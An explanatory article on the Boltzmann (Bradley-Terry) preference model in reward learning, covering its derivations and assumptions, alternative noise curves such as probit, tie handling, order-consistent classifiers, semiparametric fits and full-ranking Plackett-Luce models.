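# Proposed replacements for the Boltzmann preference model in reward learning

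## What does the Boltzmann preference model assume?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a numerical objective from human judgements. It is useful where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer to a question or a simulated robot's backflip. Usually, a person compares two answers, or two short clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one. An algorithm then uses thousands of these choices to infer a score, called the reward, for each answer or movement.

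Inferring rewards from people's choices requires a rule that links the two, and the rule has to be probabilistic because people disagree and make mistakes. Most systems use the Boltzmann preference model, in which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, this is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Researchers have since proposed many replacements: other noise curves, full rankings instead of pairs, comparisons based on the quality of decisions, mixtures of several kinds of labeller, and models without a reward. These proposals replace different assumptions of the Boltzmann model, and the assumptions are easy to miss because one short formula contains them all.

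### From a comparison to a trained system

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a single number. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response in a given situation.

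*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes one example, InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The training code split each ranking into all of its pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. To make the reward model, OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer with one that output a single number instead of a next word. OpenAI then trained the model so that the responses the contractors preferred tended to get higher numbers. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so no reward function could have matched all of their rankings.

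The last step pushes the policy towards high reward. This goes wrong if it runs unchecked, because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what the labellers saw. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

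where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this recipe to GPT-2 and found further uses for the penalty. It rewards variety in the output, and in tasks where labellers judged only the style of a passage, it kept the text coherent and on topic.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a simple formula for the best possible policy under this objective. The probability that the reference policy gives each response is multiplied by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If one response has a reward one unit above another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Small differences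 in learned reward can therefore cause very large differences in behaviour, and the size of those differences depends on the preference model that turned labels into rewards.

### The formula with numbers in it

Suppose a person chooses from a set $S$ of options, and option $i$ has reward $r_i$. The Boltzmann model gives

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(\beta r_j)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Economists know this as the multinomial logit model and programmers as a softmax; *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) mentions "Boltzmann-rational" as yet another name for the two-option case. With two options, A and B, and $\beta$ set to 1, dividing top and bottom by $\exp(r_A)$ leaves

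$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.72. With three options whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

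Reward models are usually trained to minimize the average cross-entropy loss over the dataset. This is the same as maximum likelihood, which chooses the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The loss for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. For example, if the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the Boltzmann model gives A a probability of 0.731. The loss is then $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.31$ if the labeller picks A, and $-\ln 0.269 \approx 1.31$ if the labeller picks B.

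The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap determines how much each label changes the rewards. Its size equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, which in this example is 0.27 if the labeller picks A and 0.73 if the labeller picks B. Labels that the model considered unlikely therefore change the rewards a lot, while labels it already predicted with 99% confidence hardly change them.

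Adding 100 to both rewards gives 102 and 101. The gap is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. In the general formula, adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(\beta c)$, which cancels. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level. If labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own unknown constant. OpenAI chose a level for InstructGPT by shifting the rewards so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. In theory, this choice doesn't affect the best policy, because the constant cancels when the policy's probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

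The constant $\beta$ is the inverse of a temperature, a term from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over energy levels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) calls it a rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come to choose the option with the higher reward almost always. If the two rewards differ by 1, the person chooses the higher one with probability 0.62 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 0.88 when $\beta$ is 2.

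But a gap of 2 with $\beta$ set to 1 also gives 0.88, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. For this reason, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly omits the temperature and lets the scale of the rewards take its place. The scale matters again during policy training, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\lambda$. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by trial and error is partly correcting for the scale of the fitted rewards.

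### Two ways to derive it

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. If $T$ is the full set of options and $S$ any part of it, Luce's rule reads

$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, derive the Boltzmann formula from Luce's rule. They give each option a weight $w_i = \kappa P_T(i)$, where $\kappa$ is any positive number. Multiplying the top and bottom of Luce's rule by $\kappa$ gives $P_S(i) = w_i / \sum_{k \in S} w_k$. If every option has some chance of being selected, every weight is positive and has a logarithm. Setting $r_i = \log w_i$ then gives the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. The choice of $\kappa$ adds $\log \kappa$ to every reward, which is the free constant mentioned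 earlier.

The three-option example follows the rule. Removing the option with reward 0 rescales the remaining probabilities from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27, the same values the two-option formula gives for a reward gap of 1.

Luce's rule doesn't constrain the preference probability for a single pair, because some reward gap will match any probability between 0 and 1. With three options, the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about these preferences, even though they rank the three options consistently. Hamilton and colleagues trace this multiplicative version of the condition to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

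A different derivation starts from how people choose. In what economists call a random utility model, a person perceives each option's reward $r_i$ with an error $\varepsilon_i$ and picks the option with the largest perceived reward, $u_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$. The errors are the only source of randomness, so their distribution determines the formula for the choice probabilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard assumption, which is that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Its density is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

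Option $i$ wins if its perceived reward lands at some value $x$ and all the others fall below $x$. Adding up over every possible $x$ gives

$$P(i \mid S) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(x - r_i)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{j \in S} e^{-(x - r_j)}\Big)\,dx.$$

If $W$ is the sum of $e^{r_j}$ over all the options, substituting $z = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $e^{r_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-Wz}\,dz = e^{r_i}/W$, which is again the Boltzmann formula. For two options, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) takes a shortcut, using the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution. The width of the errors acts as the temperature, so doubling the width halves $\beta$.

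Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the errors might be Gumbel. It treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the strongest of them, its distribution in common cases approaches a Gumbel distribution. If it is their average, the errors are Gaussian, which gives an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It is hard to see how anyone would decide which of these describes a contractor reading chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues give a more practical reason for the Boltzmann model's popularity, which is that it has a closed form, so the gradient used in training does too.

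The Gumbel interpretation also doesn't specify the source of the errors. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) offer a reading in which each annotator is consistent but has a personal bias for or against each response, and the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. The randomness could also come from a single person whose choices vary. A 0.73 probability of preferring A to B could therefore mean that 27% of people favour B, or that everyone favours A but chooses B by mistake 27% of the time. The formula is the same in both cases, though most people would want a chatbot to treat them differently.

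Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the model, from starting points that include entropy, exam scoring and the British playground game of conkers. The number of derivations suggests that the formula is mathematically natural, but only data on people's choices can show whether it describes people well.

### How it came into reward learning

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the two-option formula in 1928 while rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced learning from preferences to reinforcement learning in 2011. Later systems built on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. They could choose a clip, declare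 a tie or say that they could not compare the two. A tie counted as half a label for each clip, and the researchers dropped any pair that the contractors could not compare. An experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards within each clip and put the two sums into the Boltzmann formula. To justify the formula, they cited Bradley and Terry, Luce's rule and the Elo ratings used in chess, where a difference in points likewise predicts who will win. Early experiments led them to also assume a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, reasoning that people still make errors however large the difference in reward. With that change, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the higher-reward clip levels off at 0.95 instead of approaching 1.

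Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the model to text. Their labellers chose the best of four passages, which made better use of the time spent reading the prompt. The loss used the many-option formula directly. InstructGPT later trained on pairs. In September 2026, Lambert still describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind.

### Five assumptions in one formula

One assumption, as the model is usually applied, is that people compare clips of a robot's behaviour by adding up the rewards at each moment. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and point out that it leaves out where a clip starts and ends. In a task that deducts one point per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same sum. They propose comparing clips by regret instead, which is roughly how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.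 The issue matters most for robots and games, because a labeller who judges a chatbot's answer as a whole gives it a single reward, which doesn't need to be summed.

The model also assumes that the probability of a preference is a logistic function of the reward gap between the two options. Kaufmann and colleagues require only that such a link function rise with the reward gap and treat the options symmetrically, so that swapping A and B turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.27. Infinitely many other curves meet these conditions.

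Luce's rule governs choices among more than two options, and it can give implausible predictions when some of them are similar. Suppose A and B have equal rewards, so each gets half of the choices. If a near-copy of B is added, the formula gives each option a third, but a person who had been choosing A half the time would probably keep doing so. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) lists older models from economics that can avoid this problem, such as the nested logit, in which similar options share some of their error.

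The near-copy problem doesn't arise directly in systems that train only on pairs, but when the labels begin as rankings, these systems usually take the shortcut of splitting each ranking into pairs. The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses are not 36 separate judgements. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs into a single dataset, the InstructGPT reward model overfitted after one pass, so the team had to process all the pairs from a prompt together. Proposals to learn from full rankings avoid the splitting. The best known, the Plackett-Luce model, keeps Luce's rule and applies it repeatedly to the options that remain after each choice.

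The Boltzmann model also places every option on a single reward scale. If A has a higher reward than B, and B than C, then A must have a higher reward than C, so preferences cannot form a loop. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that loops can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might favor A over B, tone B over C, and length C over A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as the motive for Nash learning, which trains a policy to play a game in which each side tries to produce the preferred response.

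Finally, the model assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If half the labellers prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2 and the other half prefer B to A by the same gap, the pooled labels split 50–50 and the fitted rewards come out equal, although neither half is indifferent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the usual fit can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody deliberately chose for weighing some people's wishes against others'. The GPT-2 work offers a hint that populations can differ. Its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four-way choices, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The percentages don't show whether the labellers were more careless or wanted something else, and a single reward function cannot represent the second possibility.

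| Assumption | What the default does | Proposal that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Adds up the rewards in each clip | Comparison by regret |
| Noise curve | Uses the logistic function | Other link functions, such as the Gaussian |
| More than two options | Applies Luce's rule, or splits rankings into pairs | Full-ranking models |
| One scale | Gives every option a single number | General preference models with Nash learning |
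| One population | Fits one reward function to all labellers | Mixtures of annotator types |

Most of these proposals change one assumption in the table and keep the other four. Knox and colleagues put regret through the same logistic curve that Christiano and colleagues used for summed rewards. A mixture model can give each annotator type its own Boltzmann model. A designer could in principle combine regret, a Gaussian curve and several annotator types in one system, though each addition requires estimating more from the same labels. General preference models drop two assumptions at once, because they take two options and return a probability without computing rewards first, which leaves no reward gap for a noise curve to act on.

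*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal hidden annotator types, and that recovering them requires rankings of at least three responses. If that result holds, a developer who wants to drop the assumption of a single annotator population must also change the label format.

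## Does the exact shape of the noise curve matter?

The logistic curve is the easiest part of the Boltzmann preference model to replace. A developer can swap in another curve by changing one line of the loss function, without changing the data, the reward model or the policy training. The swap makes almost no difference for most comparisons, but it matters for pairs with a large reward gap and for training methods that use the size of the rewards as well as their order.

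### Thurstone's Gaussian curve

L. L. Thurstone published the oldest alternative in 1927. It is the random utility model with Gaussian errors in place of Gumbel ones. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation $s$, their difference is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. This gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Statisticians call this the probit curve.

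The logistic and probit curves have different widths, so a fair comparison has to rescale one of them. Dividing the reward gap by 1.7 before applying $\Phi$ brings the probit curve within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere.

| Reward gap | Logistic probability | Probit probability | Logistic loss if the label contradicts the gap | Probit loss if the label contradicts the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
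| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 4.02 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.999999998 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

At a gap of 1, it would take roughly 9,000 comparisons of the same pair to tell 0.731 from 0.722 with any confidence, but reward-model datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair. Sun and colleagues trace the preference for the logistic curve to work on chess ratings, where it fitted the results better and was easier to work with mathematically.

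The logistic and probit curves diverge in the tails. At a gap of 10, the worse option should win about once in 22,000 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 500 million under the probit. If a contractor clicks the wrong button on such a pair, the loss is about 10 under the logistic curve and about 20 under the probit. The slope of the loss matters more, because it determines how far the label moves the rewards. The logistic slope never exceeds 1, while the probit slope keeps growing with the gap, to about 3.6 at a gap of 10 and 7 at a gap of 20. A few wrong clicks on obvious pairs can therefore distort a reward model more if it is trained with the probit curve.

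Repeated slips also cap the gap that either model will fit. If labellers misclick 1% of the time on a pair where one answer is clearly better, the best-fitting gap is 4.6 under the logistic curve and 4.0 under the probit, whatever the real difference in quality. Gaps of this size are also hard to estimate precisely from the data. Under the logistic curve, raising the observed preference from 50% to 50.5% increases the fitted gap by 0.02, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% increases it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues' error bound for neural reward models likewise grows without limit as the preference probability nears 0 or 1, and they conclude that labellers should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close.

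If probit is more fragile, why does anyone use it? The main reason is algebra. A Gaussian process is a way of expressing uncertainty about a whole function, in which the rewards of any finite set of options follow a joint Gaussian distribution. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) adds Gaussian perception errors to such a process, following earlier work by Chu and Ghahramani, and so arrives at the probit curve. If the current estimate of a reward gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predicted preference is

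$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2s^2+v}}\right).$$

With $m = 1$ and $2s^2 = 1$, the prediction is 0.84 when the gap is known exactly and 0.69 when its variance is 3. The logistic curve has no exact formula of this kind. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which uses comparisons to match a user with a suitable language model, relies on the Gaussian identity for its predictions.

The convenience is only partial, because even with a probit curve, the distribution of the rewards after seeing the labels is no longer Gaussian. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* approximates this distribution with a Gaussian centred on the most probable rewards, while *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) draws random samples from the distribution itself.

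### Two cheap repairs

The simplest protection against wrong clicks is to assume a fixed 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. The predicted probability becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, so the loss on a contradictory label can never exceed $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. When a label contradicts a gap of 10, the slope of the loss is less than 0.001, compared with almost 1 without this assumption, so the label has almost no effect on training. The drawback is that correct labels also have almost no effect when they contradict a large gap that the reward model has got wrong.

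Another repair makes room for ties. Standard Bradley-Terry training needs a winner, even when the two responses are equally good. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model responses scored by GPT-4. Two answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois each scored 8.5, and the dataset still marks one of them as preferred. Guo and colleagues adopt a correction that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which an option wins only if its perceived lead exceeds a margin $\alpha$:

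$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A - \alpha).$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and equal rewards, each option wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties.

They built this into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a policy $\pi$ is the best one for some reward function under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, then

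$$r_A - r_B = \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

DPO puts the right-hand side into the logistic curve and adjusts the policy to fit the labels. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that this step is not specific to Bradley-Terry, so a designer can put the same expression into a different curve.

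Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0% to 30% ties. They tested the models on 1,500 held-out pairs without ties and on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO, even when the training set had no ties, so the advantage can't come only from the information in tied pairs. The margin also changes how clear preferences are fitted. When the preferred answer leads by less than $\alpha$, training pushes to increase that lead more strongly than it would under DPO.

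### When every label agrees

A different problem arises when no labels are wrong. The logistic curve gives a gap of 4.6 if 99% of labellers prefer A, but no finite gap is large enough if all of them do, because the curve reaches 1 only at infinity. Sun and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues (2023) with pointing out that this can make DPO overfit badly.

The effect on the policy follows from a formula in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). If a fraction $p$ of people prefer A to B and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy satisfies

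$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

At $p = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by 99. A developer who finds this too aggressive can raise $\lambda$ to 10, which cuts the factor to about 1.6. But at $p = 1$ the factor is infinite for every value of $\lambda$. The KL penalty can't constrain the policy, because the penalty is finite and the reward gap is infinite.

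Unanimous pairs are common because many pairs have only one label, which makes them unanimous even if a second labeller would have chosen differently. In practice, the reward gaps stay finite because a neural network shares its parameters across all pairs and training usually stops early, but nothing in the loss keeps them from growing.

Changing the curve doesn't solve this. Under the probit curve, the gap grows more slowly as $p$ nears 1, but it still has no limit. The 10% allowance for random answers makes the theoretical problem worse, because the predicted probability can't exceed 0.95 and any observed preference above that is best fitted by an infinite gap. Penalising extreme gaps is a more direct remedy. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's loss, separate from the one used in policy training, and proves that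 the best-fitting gap is then finite.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need to get the probabilities right, although the discussion so far assumes that it should. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Doubling every reward, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, doesn't change which response is kept. Sun and colleagues therefore ask only for order consistency, which means that a response with a higher true reward than another also has a higher learned reward.

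This requires much weaker assumptions about people. A labeller only has to be right more often than not, and to be right more often as the true gap between the options grows. The logistic and probit curves meet these conditions, as do many others. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with such a labeller will, with high probability, order most pairs correctly.

They then replace Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier. Each comparison yields two separate training examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser labelled 0. The classifier predicts from a response alone whether it is a winner, and the log-odds of that prediction serve as the reward. Any off-the-shelf classifier will work, including the decision-tree methods popular for tabular data. However, the score estimates how often a response beats a random opponent, so it depends on which opponents the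 response faced.

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments. They used three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without extra fine-tuning, and two Anthropic prompt datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model simulated the labeller, choosing the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap. The researchers varied $\beta$ so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. Training sets ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The reward models trained on them were small networks or decision trees that took numerical summaries of each response as input. For each test prompt, the trained reward model selected the response it rated highest out of 500, and the original reward model scored that response.

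Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when the labels were noisier. At a moderate noise level, the classifiers did better at every training set size. If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies an error rate of about 16%, which is in the range where the classifiers did better.

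But the simulated labels followed a logistic curve, so Bradley-Terry had exactly the right noise model in every run. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when the curve is wrong. They do show that having the right curve didn't guarantee the best choice of response, probably because the classifiers were less sensitive to individual wrong labels.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were of similar quality. Rewards differ more across prompts, and their simulated labeller made fewer mistakes when the difference in reward was large. A person might find it harder to compare an essay with a recipe than to compare two recipes, but the simulation did not model this.

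### When the size of a reward matters

Best-of-N sampling is the most favourable case for order consistency, because it compares responses to one prompt and keeps only the top-ranked one. Training a policy is more demanding, because one network has to answer every prompt, and improving on some prompts can make it worse on others.

Suppose policy X beats policy Y by a reward of 3 on one prompt and loses by 1 on each of two others. X has the higher average. Now suppose the reward model compresses large gaps, so that the lead of 3 becomes 1.5 while the gaps of 1 stay the same. Y now has the higher average, although the reward model still ranks every pair of responses correctly.

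The KL penalty has the same sensitivity. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the order is the same, but the probabilities become 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. Changing $\lambda$ can't undo this, because it scales all the reward gaps by the same factor and the error has changed their ratio. Kallus (2025) makes the general point in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that two reward functions can rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies.

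If people followed the probit curve exactly and a developer fitted each pair with the logistic, a true gap of 2 would be estimated as 2.0 and a true gap of 4 as 4.7. With $\lambda = 1$, the error on the larger gap would double the policy's odds of giving the better response rather than the worse one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would multiply those odds by about 800, though the policy would already strongly favour the better response. Confusing these two curves therefore does little harm for gaps below about 3. A curve with a very different shape could do more damage, and it is hard to know in advance which shape real labellers follow.

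### Leaving the curve unknown

Several recent methods estimate the curve along with the rewards instead of choosing it in advance. A single pair of options isn't enough to do this, because stretching the rewards and bending the curve to match would leave the probability unchanged. Three or more options give the missing information, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and most ways of stretching the gaps would break that sum. Kallus uses this argument to show that, with at least three possible responses and varied enough data, the comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and an overall scale. The developer then sets the scale by deciding how far the policy may move from the reference model.

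Kallus works directly with policies, as DPO does. The policy implies a reward gap for every pair, and the probability of a preference is some unknown rising function of that gap. Economists call this a single-index model, because everything about the pair affects the choice through one number. Kallus proposes three ways to fit it:

- One method alternates between updating the policy and refitting the best rising curve to the labels.
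- A smoother method estimates the probability for each pair from the labels of other pairs with similar gaps.
- A ranking method takes two comparisons at a time and trains on the sum of their gaps, which avoids estimating a curve.

The tests used an artificial labeller whose curve is the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At a gap of 0.5, this labeller prefers the better option 88% of the time with no shift, but only 51% of the time at the largest shift. Even at the largest shift, it is almost always right beyond a gap of 2.5. In a small simulated problem with 10 actions and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the shift grew, DPO earned less reward, while the smoothing method remained the best. The alternating method was also robust but did less well overall, and the ranking method helped only when the shift was small.

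Kallus repeated the test with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and simulated labels on 5,000 prompts. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic. This time the ranking method was the most stable, and the two methods that estimate a curve were noisy. Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. The experiment also can't show whether human labellers have a curve that is flat in the middle, the condition under which the new methods helped.

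These methods are harder to run than DPO. On Qwen3, the smoothing method stored up to 4,096 earlier comparisons, and the alternating method refitted its curve every 50 steps. Both mixed in 5% of the ordinary logistic curve to keep training stable. The smoothing method also can't distinguish a reward function from its negative, so it needs a separate check that the policy hasn't learned to produce the worst response.

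*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) applies the alternating idea to sports. The method starts with a normal Bradley-Terry fit, then replaces the logistic curve with the rising curve that best matches the observed win rates. If pairs with a larger rating gap have a lower win rate than pairs with a smaller gap, the method merges the two groups and assigns both their average win rate. It then refits the ratings using the new curve and can repeat the cycle.

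Yamasaki tested the method on football, baseball and tennis results, and on simulated players whose results followed a curve with much heavier tails than the logistic. It usually ranked players better, but the gains were small. In simulations with 25 matches per pair and 90% of the pairs used for training, a rank-correlation score rose from about 0.79 to 0.80. Some of the improvement came from declaring a tie where the data could not support a ranking. Too many cycles caused overfitting, and one update of the curve was often enough. The fitted curve can also give a result a probability of exactly 0, which makes the usual logarithmic loss infinite if that result occurs.

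*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the alternation. Its method needs a continuous measurement that is known to influence the outcome, such as the difference between two basketball teams' recent winning percentages. The method uses variation in this measurement to estimate the unknown curve, then calculates the ratings by least squares. It isn't obvious what measurement could be used for chatbot answers. The running time also grows with the fourth power of the number of items, so twice as many items take 16 times as long.

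In simulations with Gaussian noise, Song and colleagues' method had an average error of about −0.01 for the highest rating they reported, against 0.17 for Bradley-Terry. With standard logistic noise, Bradley-Terry was better, at 0.01 against −0.07. Another of their tests suggests that the Gaussian result is not strong evidence against the logistic curve. When the noise was logistic but narrower than the standard version, Bradley-Terry's error was 0.21, even though the shape of its curve was correct. They had fixed the Bradley-Terry model's scale to make the comparison fair, so most of its error probably came from the width of the noise. An ordinary reward model can compensate for a difference in width by rescaling its rewards.

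Other researchers let the noise differ from one response to the next. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, then calculates how often a rating drawn for one response would exceed a rating drawn for the other. The distribution for a response that divides opinion can have two peaks. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but its main table compares systems built on different language models. On one of its four benchmarks, a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters scored 68.3, higher than every version of the new method.

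Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, offer a better-controlled comparison because they add their method to a finished reward model and measure the change. An extra network, less than 3% of the reward model's size, learns which rewards are plausible for each response and adjusts the score accordingly. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.1% on pairs that test harmlessness and from 48.6% to 53.0% on pairs that test helpfulness. However, before training the extra network, they discarded the roughly 25% of pairs on which the original model disagreed with the label, so some of the gain may come from cleaner data rather than a better description of the noise.

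## Does a full ranking teach more than pairs?

When a labeller has already read a prompt and nine answers, ranking all nine takes less work than judging each of the 36 pairs separately. Methods that learn from full rankings are designed to use the whole order at once. They keep the Boltzmann model's noise and single reward scale, and change only the form of the data.

The standard method is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until none are left. Each pick follows the Boltzmann formula. If $r_k$ is the reward of the response in place $k$ and $\beta$ is 1, a ranking of $K$ responses has probability

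$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r_j)}.$$

Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1) = 0.665$. B then beats C with probability 0.731, leaving C last. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 \approx 0.49$, while the reverse order has probability 0.02. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

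The random utility model with Gumbel errors gives the same probabilities if the labeller sorts the responses by perceived reward. Each response then has a single error that affects every comparison involving it.

### Splitting the ranking into pairs

The common alternative, rank-breaking, replaces the ranking with all the pairs it implies and trains on them as if they were separate judgements. The ranking A, B, C becomes "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C", with probabilities 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731. Their product is 0.47, close to the Plackett-Luce figure of 0.49. But rank-breaking also gives a total probability of 13% to outcomes where the three preferences form a loop, which no ranking can contain.

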